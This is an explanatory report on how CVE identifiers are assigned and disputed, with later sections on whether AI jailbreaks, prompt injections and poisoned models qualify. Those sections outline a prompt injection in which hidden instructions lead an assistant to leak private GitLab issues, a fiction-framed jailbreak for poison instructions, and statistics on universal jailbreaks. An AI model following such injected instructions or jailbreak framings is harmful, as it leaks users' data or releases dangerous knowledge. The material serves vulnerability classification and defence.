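People outside universities want credit too. A member of the Linux kernel's security list, commenting on the blog post *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023), called CVE the "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer" and guessed that only a quarter to a third of CVEs really concern security. That is one annoyed developer's estimate, but others describe the same behaviour. *Why I stopped fuzzing research* criticises people who reported bugs in an audio library without searching its bug tracker, where the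 same bugs were already listed. According to the post, MITRE assigned CVEs to issues that somebody had already reported.

Critics call the most mechanical way of producing weak CVE records "CVE farming". Hobby programmers publish small web applications on free code sites, and many of these are the same program with a new name and design. A reporter finds a flaw in one, gets a CVE ID, and then looks for the same file in the next. VulnDB, a commercial database unrelated to VulDB, has a single entry for one such flaw in 34 products by the same programmer, and that entry links to 34 CVE IDs.

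Under the counting rules, a CNA should assign one ID when products share the faulty code, but separate IDs when it is unsure whether they do. A CNA that never compares the products will always be unsure, so it can assign 34 IDs without clearly breaking a rule.

### Why assigners rarely refuse

Schloegel and colleagues blame questionable CVEs mainly on the gap between the people who own the code and the CNA of last resort that judges the report. If Quillon's maintainer is not a CNA, MITRE has to decide whether the crash is a vulnerability. MITRE needs only a plausible description and a public link to accept the report, but to refuse it with confidence, it would need to know which programs use Quillon, whether they open files from strangers, and what an attacker could do with the overwritten memory.

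A harmless feature can be mistaken for a flaw. CVE-2020-28435 concerns a JavaScript library that lets programs run ffmpeg, a video tool. The library's `execute` function passes its input to the operating system as a command. The report described this as command injection, a serious type of flaw in which an attacker slips commands into a program. But the function is meant to run commands, and any program that uses it has to decide which commands to allow.

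An assigner also risks more by refusing a valid report than by accepting a false one. If attackers later use a flaw that MITRE turned away, people can blame MITRE. If MITRE accepts a false report, most of the burden falls on maintainers and users. Companies run scanners that search their software for components with CVEs, and then ask the developers for fixes. One commenter on the 2023 blog post had worked on an open-source project that included many outside libraries. Its users filed about 50 such requests in four years, and none involved a flaw that attackers could exploit in that project.

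Maintainers often have no chance to object before a CVE record is published. MITRE says that disputes after publication are more common than disputes before it, and can arise when a supplier has no security process or communication breaks down. One record that Schloegel and colleagues found, CVE-2021-40893, links to a report with the line "Contacted maintainer?: No".

Telling the maintainer first doesn't guarantee agreement either. Researchers reported the findings of one paper, which the study labels Opposed-4, to the vendor and then to the US Computer Emergency Response Team. The reports led to 11 CVEs, and the vendor disputed six. For four of those, it argued that the attack would work only if users installed a malicious app despite Android's warnings.

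### Why companies may assign too few

A company that assigns CVE IDs to its own products has the opposite temptation. It knows the code well enough to judge a report, but customers may take a long list of CVEs as a sign of poor quality. Several survey respondents had dealt with reluctant vendors. One said a vendor had refused an ID because it was unwilling or unable to fix the bug. Others said vendors saw CVEs as shameful or wanted to protect their reputation.

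These are anecdotes, and better evidence would be hard to collect because nobody keeps a list of flaws that companies chose not to number. The previous section's figure of 99% agreement for ordinary CNAs also leaves out those flaws.

A researcher can appeal a refusal. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the program, describe a case where a vendor's CNA disagreed over a report with another CNA acting for a researcher. The researcher's CNA took the dispute to MITRE, acting as a top-level Root, and eventually published the CVE record itself. Unlike this researcher, many reporters have no CNA to argue their case.

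Programmers at companies also have a reason to exaggerate. The kernel developer who coined "Curriculum Vitae Enhancer" mentioned a talk by Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux maintainer, about programmers who want to add a fix to an older version of their product. Their managers may allow this only for security problems, so the programmers sometimes have to pass off an ordinary bug as a security problem.

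### How a maintainer disputes a record

The CVE Program's *Policy and Procedure for Disputing a CVE Record* (2022) set out the steps for disputing a record, and the current *CNA Rules v4.2.0* still refer to a policy of that name. Suppose MITRE has published a CVE record for a crash in Quillon, and Quillon's maintainer considers the crash harmless.

To dispute a record, the maintainer sends a written explanation to the CNA responsible for it, in this case MITRE. The explanation should include evidence, such as a discussion in the bug tracker, the project's security policy or the results of an engineer's tests. MITRE has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and another five to decide. MITRE can extend the deadline if it tells both sides, but if the extension exceeds 15 business days, the maintainer can take the dispute to a Root.

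If MITRE agrees, it changes the record. Otherwise, the maintainer can appeal to the Root and then to the top-level Root above it, each of which follows the same procedure. The final appeal goes to the Council of Roots, which can decide the case or decline to hear it. A dispute that used the full time at all four levels would take 32 business days, even without extensions.

The organisation that published the record (the CNA) makes the first decision on a dispute, and even a successful dispute may not remove the record. If appeals end and the dispute is valid but the CNA still will not change the record, a CNA of last resort adds the disputed tag and an explanation. The policy also allows a dispute when there is too little information to prove either side right.

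Schloegel and colleagues object that this puts the burden of proof on the maintainer. The person requesting the ID needs little evidence, but the maintainer then has to show that the flaw is harmless. This is usually harder, because one working attack is enough to prove a flaw dangerous, while Quillon's maintainer might have to consider every program that uses the library to prove it harmless. VulDB asks anyone disputing its entries to supply their reasoning "including a proof". Many maintainers never dispute a record, according to Schloegel and colleagues, because they do not know the procedure exists.

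### The bug in curl

curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its --retry-delay option sets how many seconds curl waits before it repeats a failed transfer. curl multiplies that number by 1,000 to get milliseconds, and a very large number wraps round to a small one, as in Quillon. If a user asks for 18,446,744,073,709,552 seconds, or about 585 million years, an affected version tries again after 384 milliseconds. (The 2023 blog post says 384 seconds, but one of its readers corrected the unit.)

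A user reported the problem on 27 July 2019. curl's security team decided it was an ordinary bug, fixed it two days later and released the fix that September.

Four years later, on 22 August 2023, the bug reappeared as CVE-2020-19909, an ID that an anonymous person had requested. curl's developers found out on 25 August, when someone mentioned it on their mailing list. By then the National Vulnerability Database had given the bug a critical severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* that night and asked MITRE to reject the record.

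MITRE refused the request. Its answer appears on curl's own page about the CVE, *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023). MITRE said there were "multiple perspectives" on whether the information was useful. It considered the integer overflow a valid weakness that could lead to a denial of service if curl repeated requests much more often than the user had asked. It marked the record as disputed and closed the request.

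This argument is weak because it holds only if an attacker can set the option on somebody else's command line. Anyone with that access could do far more damage with other commands. One reader of the blog post pointed out that rm, the standard command for deleting files, is much more dangerous.

The severity score was easier to change. In *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), Stenberg reported that the database's maintainers said the record had contained very little information, and that their policy in such cases was to assume the worst. They now proposed 3.3, a low score. The first score had assumed a network attack with severe effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability, while the new one assumed a local attack with a small effect on availability. Stenberg was pleased with the change but noted that the maintainers had cited Reddit discussions and had not referred to the code.

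A second dispute ended differently, with the record rejected. In late December 2023, another anonymous request produced CVE-2023-52071, which became public on 30 January 2024. curl had become a CNA in the meantime, but it could not reject an ID that MITRE had assigned. MITRE's reply, which Stenberg quotes in his post *DISPUTED, not REJECTED* (2024), was that it believed the issue deserved an ID and worried that the reporter would object if curl rejected the record, which would confuse the public. curl appealed through Red Hat, its Root. By 23 February the record was marked as rejected, though Stenberg learned of it only from someone in an online discussion.

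Stenberg argues that the CVE program was designed to protect honest reporters from dishonest companies and does little for honest maintainers when a reporter is careless. The second case shows that an appeal can succeed, but Stenberg had a popular blog and the support of a Root, and few volunteer maintainers have either.

### Records that stay disputed

The first curl record kept its disputed tag when MITRE closed the request. The CVE Board (2025) discussed such records on 1 October 2025 and recognised that its policy still had problems with "permanently disputed records". Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision in each case. Others preferred to keep both views in the record, so that users could decide according to how they run the software. The Board asked a working group to list all open disputed records for review, but the minutes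 show no change of policy.

Older MITRE guidance supports the second view. According to *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, one person's vulnerability may be another person's intended feature. This is a fair reason to keep a record when people disagree about definitions, such as whether a flaw that only an administrator can exploit is a vulnerability, but a poor one when they disagree about facts, such as whether a crash happens. Tagging a record as disputed also does little for anyone who only counts IDs, since the record still adds to the total.

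### Why Python, curl and Linux became CNAs

Maintainers can avoid many of these disputes by becoming CNAs, because a CNA gets the first chance to judge reports about its own software. The Python Software Foundation (2023) became one in August 2023, for the Python language and its package installer, pip. It promised faster IDs, better records and paid staff in place of volunteers, and wanted the projects' own security teams to take part when somebody reported a flaw. Around the same time, the foundation found three CVE IDs for Python that its security team had not known about.

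curl followed in January 2024, with less enthusiasm. "We do not particularly want to be a CNA", Stenberg wrote in *curl is a CNA* (2024), but the project hoped to make it harder for people to file "stupid" CVEs. Stenberg had complained earlier that this was basically the only way to prevent bad records, and that the paperwork took time from more useful work.

The Linux kernel became a CNA in February 2024. One reason, according to Kroah-Hartman in Slashdot's *Linux Becomes a CVE Numbering Authority (Like Curl and Python)*, was to stop outsiders from assigning IDs without the project's involvement. But the kernel team then chose to assign a CVE ID to any bug fix that might matter for security, once the fix is available. Almost any kernel bug might let an attacker break into a system, and this is often unclear when someone fixes the bug.

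The Linux kernel project went from assigning no CVEs to being the third-largest assigner in 2024 and the largest in 2025 (Kroah-Hartman, 2025, *Linux CVEs, more than you ever wanted to know*). We can infer little from this rise about whether Linux became less safe, because the project had changed who assigned CVEs and what they assigned them for. Schloegel and colleagues suggest that the kernel's approach might reduce the number of weak claims in the long run, because a CVE ID loses its prestige when almost every fix gets one.

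### The case for lenient assignment

A good reason to assign IDs leniently is that a missing record can do more harm than an unnecessary one. If Quillon's crash turns out to be exploitable and has no ID, scanners may not flag it and some companies may not install the fix. An ID for a harmless crash only wastes some of people's time. When nobody knows whether the crash is exploitable, it can be sensible to assign the ID.

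Some readers of Stenberg's first post defended outsiders' right to file CVEs. One pointed out that vendors would hide vulnerabilities if only maintainers could report them. Another asked about abandoned software, whose users still need to know about flaws that no maintainer is left to confirm. Requiring the maintainer's approval for every CVE would fail users in both cases.

This is a stronger argument for creating doubtful records than for keeping them. When curl's bug became public as a CVE, the maintainers had already examined it, fixed it and explained why they thought it harmless, so MITRE no longer had to decide without that information. The argument also depends on the idea that unnecessary records do little harm, which was more plausible when there were fewer of them.

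### More records than anyone can check

Submissions of new CVE records to the National Vulnerability Database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). In the first three months of 2026, they were almost a third higher than a year earlier. NIST's staff added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

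On 15 April 2026, NIST therefore adopted the priority categories described earlier and began listing all other records as "lowest priority". It moved the unanalysed records it had received before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. NIST no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, though anyone can ask it to look at a particular record.

The change removes a second opinion that was sometimes poor, as the 9.8 for curl shows, but it also makes the assigning organisation more important. A weak record for an obscure program may now keep its assigner's score, or have no score, unless somebody complains.

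AI tools have added to the volume of reports. The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on the subject on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they now received at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. They complained of duplicates, false positives and reports that treated ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Jessy Ayala, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, said some AI-assisted reports cite files and functions that do not exist in the software.

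Several participants said obviously bad reports were becoming rarer, but this did not always help. A wrong report may now be long and well written, so a maintainer has to investigate it before dismissing it. Stig Palmquist, speaking for an archive of open-source software, asked reporters to keep submissions short and include a test or proposed fix. Palmquist also wanted stronger rewards for fixing flaws, since most of the credit now goes to finding them.

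The organisations that assign IDs, called CNAs, are under pressure too. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency and a CNA of last resort, said that such CNAs may have to decide on incomplete information. They rely on maintainers to check the claims, but maintainers are overloaded too. AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the ID.

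Researchers at the forum generally reported more benefits from automation than maintainers did, and some teams used AI to reproduce flaws or write CVE records. A minority had seen no real change. The organisers treated their poll as a trial, and people with a problem were probably more likely to attend, so the answers cannot show how common each experience is.

In a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled", Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security objected to the alarm over rising numbers. He argued that CVE is a naming system, and that part of the growth comes from more organisations looking for flaws and reporting them. Only a small fraction of the records need urgent action. Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence, another speaker, said the number of published vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number attackers use.

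A review of recent Linux records supports this view. Alsawaf (2026), a kernel developer at the software company CIQ, described it in a message to a security mailing list under the subject *432 Linux kernel CVEs*. The review used Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs published between 1 and 23 July 2026. The first models excluded 214 based on their descriptions. Others read the code changes for the remaining 267 and kept 63, and a closer analysis reduced those to 27. Claude then tried to refute each of the 27.

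Alsawaf considered the nine remaining CVEs serious for particular systems, such as servers with a certain network card in an unusual mode, but none was an emergency for Linux users in general. The final checks overturned two findings that earlier steps had rated as serious, and Alsawaf warned against trusting a single pass by a model. The sorting cost about $192, not counting the work of checking and writing up the results.

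## Which flaws in AI systems get CVE numbers today?

Some flaws in AI products already have CVE IDs, mainly application-level ones such as prompt injections that expose private data. Jailbreaks usually don't get IDs. The CVE program's rules allow IDs for jailbreaks but don't require them, so the decision depends largely on the companies that make the models.

### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

The CVE Program's rules do not mention jailbreaks, but they do mention AI in rule 4.2.3, which forbids CNAs to base a decision solely on the type of technology. A CNA therefore cannot refuse a report simply because the flaw is in a model, and must apply the same definition of a vulnerability that it would apply to Quillon.

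Suppose a user gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison, which it would normally refuse to do, by asking for a scene from a novel. The user has not read anyone else's data, changed a stored file or stopped a service, so the part of the definition about confidentiality, integrity and availability fits poorly. The other part covers behaviour that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The developer had a policy against explaining how to make poisons, and the user got round it.

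It is less clear that this was a security policy. Such policies usually determine who may read, change or run something, whereas this one determines what the chatbot should tell anyone. A developer could argue that keeping dangerous knowledge from strangers is a form of access control. The rules let the CNA decide.

Another rule (4.1.6) weighs against assigning a CVE number, because getting past an "inherently imperfect" technique for detecting attacks or making them harder should not normally count as a vulnerability. A virus scanner, for example, will always miss some viruses, and each new virus it misses is not a separate flaw in the scanner. The same exclusion covers a reworded prompt that gets past a separate filter the chatbot's developer uses to screen for dangerous requests. It is harder to say whether the rule covers refusals that the developer trained into the model. They are just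 as imperfect, but they are part of the product's own behaviour rather than a second layer that watches for attacks.

The rule gives two examples of exceptions. The first is a specific vulnerability in a safeguard's implementation. For example, if a filter checks only the first 2,000 words of a prompt, a user can put a forbidden request after them, and a programmer can fix the filter. The second is a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". A high attack success rate might be evidence of this, but the rule sets no threshold. Someone would also have to decide whether the rate shows a failure of the whole technique or only of one model's version of it.

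The exclusion seems the better fit for a jailbreak that only produces text, but the case is different when the safeguard enforces a permission. If an employee gets a company's assistant to reveal a colleague's salary by telling it a made-up story, private data has still leaked.

The exclusion in 4.1.6 is only a recommendation. The wording is "SHOULD NOT", which in the rules means "not recommended", rather than "MUST NOT", which means "prohibited". A CNA could therefore assign an ID to the poison jailbreak without breaking the rule. If the chatbot's developer decided that the jailbreak was a vulnerability, other CNAs should normally agree.

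Which flaws get CVE numbers could also change over time. CNAs may recognise new kinds of vulnerability when expectations change, as happened with protocols that send data unencrypted. If a consensus develops about a "vulnerability-like" issue, the CVE program must consider whether to update its rules.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic number

OpenAI (2025) is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. Its CVE policy, published on 20 November 2025, covers technical flaws that people outside the company report. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses", which the company asks people to report through separate safety channels.

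The policy also limits IDs to flaws that are exploitable and important, and excludes misconfigurations and fixes that only add an extra layer of defence. The company generally assigns IDs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to flaws on its own servers.

A practical reason for leaving out servers is that customers have nothing to install when the company repairs its own server. The CVE Program recommends an ID when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people outside the company need to act or assess their risk. A minor server bug that the company has already fixed may meet neither condition. A leak of customers' conversations could meet both, because the customers would want to know what had leaked.

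The rules clearly provide for some IDs for hosted services, since they require a special tag for records that concern only those services. They also forbid a CNA from excluding a flaw solely because it is in a cloud service. OpenAI's policy doesn't openly contradict these rules, because it includes the word "generally". But the number of CVE IDs the company publishes will be a poor measure of how many flaws its hosted products have had.

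If OpenAI confirms a private report of a server flaw but declines to give it a CVE ID, the researcher can now go directly to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) of last resort, which may assign one.

A jailbreak would have a harder route to a CVE number. While it is private, the request would go through the dispute procedure. Once it is public, the company's advance refusal appears to oblige a Root to decide. The company's policy calls jailbreaks "AI model safety vulnerabilities" to separate them from security flaws, so a researcher could make only a weak argument that the phrase already concedes that jailbreaks qualify.

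*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, with a scope covering vulnerabilities in software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. OpenAI, by contrast, generally does not assign CVE numbers to flaws in its services. Anthropic still has to decide what counts as a flaw within its scope, and the wording Callahan reports does not settle whether a jailbreak of a Claude model is a vulnerability in a service.

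Anthropic's role as a CNA for its own products is separate from a pilot for an "AI Researcher CNA". The CVE Program proposed that role because frontier AI companies may discover vulnerabilities faster than its existing processes can handle. If Claude finds the overflow in Quillon, the resulting ID is for a flaw in an image library, so a count of flaws in AI systems would have to exclude it, even if an AI company found the flaw and requested the ID.

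### A leak with a number and a jailbreak without one

CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss problems in posts called issues, some of them private. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record, dated 13 February 2025, lists GitLab EE versions from 16.0 onwards as affected and releases 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as repaired. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps a copy of the record.

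The record's summary does not describe the attack in detail, but attacks of this kind usually need a victim with more access than the attacker. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a public comment. A user who can see the private issue then asks an AI assistant to summarise the discussion. The assistant follows the hidden instructions and copies the private text somewhere the attacker can read it.

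This flaw fits the CVE definition easily. Leaking private data is a loss of confidentiality, and customers can check their version number and install an update. GitLab could stop the leak by closing the route from the private issue to the attacker, without having to make the model ignore every malicious instruction.

Similar records continue to appear. The GCVE database lists CVE-2026-78379 under the same type of weakness. This flaw affects Amazon's strands-agents-tools, a package for building AI agents, and the fix is again an update, to version 0.8.5 or later.

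Suppose the poison jailbreak works on ChatGPT. The user gets text that OpenAI did not want the model to write, but no private data. OpenAI's policy excludes the jailbreak from its CVE process, so the security team would not reserve an ID. Its safety staff might still retrain the model or adjust a filter, but customers would then have no update to install and probably no version number to check.

Prompt injection in a hosted chatbot is a less clear-cut case. Keller, in *No CVE, no problem*, a blog post for the security company Zafran, mentions seven issues in ChatGPT that might allow attackers to leak personal data. Keller says such cases typically get no CVE ID because they concern the system's behaviour rather than a single defect that someone can patch.

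That explanation is incomplete, because GitLab's flaw also involved a model following the wrong instructions. Another likely reason is that ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. Under a policy like OpenAI's, a leak identical to GitLab's could be left without an ID if it occurred only in a hosted product. Whether a prompt injection has an ID is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

GitLab's record also includes a weakness type, CWE-1427, from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CWE-1427 covers software that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. The guidance for the entry, which CIRCL reproduces, includes a warning that the root cause of a jailbreak might be a different weakness, and a similar warning about prompts that include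 material from untrusted third parties.

Two other entries concern AI more broadly. CWE-1426 covers software that doesn't properly check a model's output before using it. CWE-1039 covers automated recognition systems that mishandle inputs altered to fool them, such as a road sign with a few misleading marks. According to a Cisco blog post, version 4.15 of the list introduced CWE-1426 and updated CWE-1039 as an AI-related weakness.

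The security community already has a name, CWE-1039, for at least one kind of weakness that can be in the trained model itself. But a CWE number identifies a type of mistake that thousands of products could share. A CVE ID requires a particular product in which somebody can exploit the mistake.

### The unfinished playbook

The CVE program formed an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to Keller, and has been trying to write clearer guidance on AI since then. By December the group had 30 members and had developed a survey on what is "CVE-able" in AI (CVE Program, 2024). In January 2025 the CVE Board heard that the group was drafting a statement of the program's position, which would later guide CNAs. According to the Board's minutes, a blog post followed on 18 February, with comments from a sister group that works on AI entries for the CWE list.

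The group then began writing a playbook for sorting reports about AI and assigning IDs to them. According to the CVE Board, the group planned to review a first draft on 12 May 2025, but in late June the Board heard that a first draft was due by 7 July. The group had meanwhile compiled a sample of existing AI-related CVE records.

The CVE Board discussed the draft on 1 October 2025. The draft was for organisations that release products containing AI, and it dealt with problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Board members asked for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. They had not yet decided whether to publish the result as a white paper or a blog post.

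According to Keller, one of the group's early conclusions is that prompt injections that only get past a detector generally should not receive CVE IDs, but those that expose personal data or reveal hidden functions can. This matches the imperfect-techniques rule and explains GitLab's ID.

Some attacks do both, however. An email that makes an assistant forward its user's mail might also be worded to get past a filter. Under the group's distinction, the leak would get an ID whatever wording the attacker used, but a new wording that gets past the filter without causing a leak would not.

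No final version of the playbook appears to be public. It is not among the six companion documents listed in the August 2026 edition of the CVE Program's rules, though that list is not exhaustive. According to the CVE Board, participants at an autumn 2025 workshop had asked for more on AI-related vulnerabilities. But the CVE Program's July 2026 forum was about using AI to find flaws, and its notes mention attacks on AI products only briefly. CNAs still have to rely mainly on the general rules and their own policies.

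### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's blog post *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the current practice. It describes a model as a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework (the software that loads and runs models) uses it. The company argues that most attacks on models exploit either normal operation or a mistake in the surrounding system.

In the post, NVIDIA proposes two conditions for a CVE ID. The model must have failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and the problem must be specific to one model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks either condition is almost never met, and it goes through the main kinds of attack to show why.

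| Attack | Where NVIDIA locates the problem |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it many times | The service allows unrestricted queries or returns too much detail |
| Recovering private training data from a model's answers | The system lacks privacy protection or monitoring of queries |
| Causing wrong or forbidden outputs, including by jailbreaks | The application fails to detect or limit hostile inputs |
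| Hiding malicious code in a model file | The file format or the framework is unsafe |
| Poisoning the training data | The trained model may itself contain a traceable flaw |

The argument is most convincing for the fourth kind. Switching to a safer format removes the danger without changing the model's behaviour, so a CVE ID for the framework identifies what users need to repair.

In the post, NVIDIA compares jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which an attacker sends database commands through an input such as a website's search box. The database runs the commands as designed, and the fault lies with the website that passed them on. NVIDIA argues that an application is similarly at fault if it lets hostile prompts reach a model.

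One objection is that the argument rests on an incomplete definition. NVIDIA describes a CVE vulnerability as a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability, and leaves out the part about security policies. As the poison example showed, that is the part under which a jailbreak might qualify.

Whether the model works as intended also depends on how its intended function is described. A model meant only to turn inputs into outputs can never fail, but if its developer trained it to refuse certain requests, a jailbreak makes it fail at something it was meant to do. Similarly, people still consider Quillon flawed even though its multiplication follows the processor's rules exactly when it wraps round.

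The comparison with databases is also weaker than it looks. A website can send commands and user input to a database separately, so the database never executes user input as a command. A language model receives both as text, and the application's programmer has no equally reliable way to separate them.

CVE Program rule 4.2.14 covers a similar problem. If programmers can use another product's function safely, each application that uses it unsafely gets its own ID, but if there is no safe way to use it, one ID covers them all. If no application can safely give untrusted text to a particular model, this rule would favour one ID for the model's flaw. A CNA that is unsure should give each application its own ID, which is how prompt injections get IDs now.

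NVIDIA's exception for poisoned models gives opponents their best argument. An attacker can add malicious examples to the training data to teach an image classifier to mislabel any picture that contains a hidden mark. NVIDIA accepts that such a model might deserve a CVE ID, because the flaw is reproducible and belongs to specific weights (the numbers that training produces). The rules partly support this, since they allow a CNA to treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious.

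But suppose an accident in training makes another classifier mislabel every picture with a certain mark. Its users face the same danger as the poisoned model's users and need the same warning. CVE records for ordinary software do not depend on whether a programmer introduced the flaw on purpose. If the poisoned model's flaw is traceable enough for an ID, the accidental one should be too.

Even if this reply is right, not every jailbreak should qualify for a CVE number. NVIDIA's second test is still a good one, because a model's users could not act on an ID that meant only that the model can be jailbroken. An ID for a particular failure that affects one release and not the next would be more useful.

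Keller argues for such identifiers because, without them, findings are scattered across blogs and advisories, suppliers use different names for the same issue, and security teams cannot easily remove duplicates. Mann and Christey made the same complaint about ordinary software in 1999. It is also unclear whether jailbreaks can be separated from one another as cleanly as software bugs.

### Thirteen or 2,130

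Counts of AI-related CVEs vary widely because there is no agreed definition of the category. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found four for 2024, all prompt injections, and 13 for 2025 up to the time of writing. Another firm counted 2,130 for 2025. The CVE list has about 40,000 records with a 2025 number, so the AI share is about 0.03% by the first count and about 5% by the second.

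The first count covers only part of the year, but even if it had doubled by December, the second would still be about 80 times as large. The two firms must have been counting different things. Fluency Security searched for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations, and excluded what it called secondary tooling, such as WordPress plugins with AI features. A broader count could include those plugins and any flaw in a program that runs models, even an ordinary software bug.

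Even the year can be ambiguous. GitLab's record has a 2024 number but came out in February 2025, so its year depends on whether records are counted by number or by publication date. One record makes a noticeable difference when the total for a year is four.

Neither total should be used to estimate how many flaws AI systems have. A company that leaves out flaws in its servers lowers both totals, and a CNA that assigns a CVE number to every minor bug in a model-loading library raises the broader one. Both totals would include almost no jailbreaks.

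In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) analysed CVE records from 2021 to 2025 to find out whether the CVE program is ready for flaws in AI. Several AI agents sorted the records into Non-AI, AI Supply Chain and Adversarial AI. They used an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which one agent typically proposes a label and another checks it.

These categories help explain why the totals differ. A login error in a chatbot's website might be Non-AI even though an AI company made the product. Malicious code in a model file would probably belong to AI Supply Chain, and GitLab's prompt injection to Adversarial AI. Someone who counts only Adversarial AI flaws will get a much smaller total than someone who counts every flaw in an AI product.

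Even careful sorting of records afterwards has limits. If a record describes an information leak without mentioning that a model caused it, neither a person nor an AI agent can tell from the description that it belongs in the count. CWE numbers, which identify types of weakness, help only partly, because the CVE Program recommends them but does not require them, and one record may list several.

According to the CVE Board, the AI Working Group planned in spring 2025 to discuss a proposal for AI tags on CVE records. The organisation that assigned the ID, which usually knows how the product works, could then add the tag itself. The August 2026 rules list tags for disputed records, unsupported products and hosted services, but none for AI.

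## Can jailbreaks and other flaws of a model be counted one by one?

Anyone who counts jailbreaks has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. For crashes in Quillon, a programmer can settle this by checking which repair stops which crash. A jailbreak usually has no faulty line of code behind it, so a registry would have to count something else, which could be prompts, wording templates, techniques, underlying causes in the model, or fixes. Depending on the choice, the totals for a single experiment can differ by a factor of several hundred.

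### From 600 prompts to one technique

Suppose a researcher studies one technique, presenting a forbidden request as part of a work of fiction. The researcher writes four templates and puts each of 50 forbidden requests into every template, which makes 200 prompts. The researcher then sends every prompt to three chatbots: Alder Large and Alder Small, from an imaginary developer called Alder, and Birch, from an imaginary rival also called Birch. Every prompt works on every chatbot.

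| Unit | What the researcher counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Each successful text on each model | 600 |
| Wording template | Each wording on each model | 12 |
| Technique on a model | The technique once for each model | 3 |
| Fix | One repair by each developer | 2 |
| Technique | The technique once, whatever the model | 1 |
| Underlying cause | Each separate weakness in the models | Unknown |

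A researcher could report any of the known totals as the number of jailbreaks found. Prompts are the easiest unit to check, because anyone can send them again, but their count is also the easiest to inflate. The researcher could send 50 more requests and reach 1,200 successful prompts without learning anything new about the technique.

In practice, the supply of prompts is almost unlimited. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, collects 67 building blocks for jailbreaks: 23 ways of framing a request, 21 additions such as an appeal to false authority, 17 ways of transforming the text, and 6 follow-up messages. These combine into more than 100 million variants, and an attacker can use each one with any number of requests.

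The researchers called a variant a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the test requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In July 2026, a random sample of 1,000 variants contained 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced tester put together another 500 variants, which contained 385 for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither set contained any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

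Timm and colleagues conclude that the tester had sharpened attacks on the same weak points. The tester's higher totals therefore do not mean that Grok and Gemini had hundreds of further flaws. The ten combinations of model and field ranked in almost the same order by success rate with the random variants as with the expert ones (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match).

They also correct for near-duplicates when they estimate what it costs an attacker to find a jailbreak. The overlap between two jailbreaks is the number of building blocks they share, divided by the number of different blocks across both. Under their formula, n equally reliable jailbreaks with the same overlap r between each pair count as n / (1 + (n − 1)r). If ten jailbreaks have four blocks each and each pair shares two, the overlap is 2/6 and the ten count as 2.5.

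The totals of 63 and 385 do not include this correction. Even with it, they would still measure how much the prompts overlap, but two prompts that share no blocks might exploit the same weakness in the model.

### How fuzzing reduces crashes to bugs

People who test software by fuzzing have the same problem, since one bug can cause thousands of crashes. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes three automatic ways to group crashes by bug. One compares the routes the program took through its code, which is how the fuzzer AFL decides that a crash is "unique". Another, stack hashing, compares the functions that were in progress when the program crashed. The third works backwards from the crash to find where the bad data came from.

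Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, measured how well the first two work. They took 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a program that decodes the names compilers give to functions. AFL and a modified version called AFLFast had marked all these crashes as unique.

Programmers had kept repairing cxxfilt in the years since that version came out. The researchers built 812 later versions, ran every input on each, and noted which change stopped each crash. Because a crash can stop by chance while the bug remains, they used tools that detect memory errors even when the program keeps running. They also read each change, and split one large batch of changes into five separate repairs.

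Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs, so counting by route had overstated the number of bugs by a factor of more than 6,000. Stack hashing did better but still produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, 362 of them for one bug. About 16% of the groups also mixed crashes from different bugs. One of the nine bugs appeared in only two inputs, both grouped with crashes from other bugs, so a researcher who kept one crash per group could have missed it.

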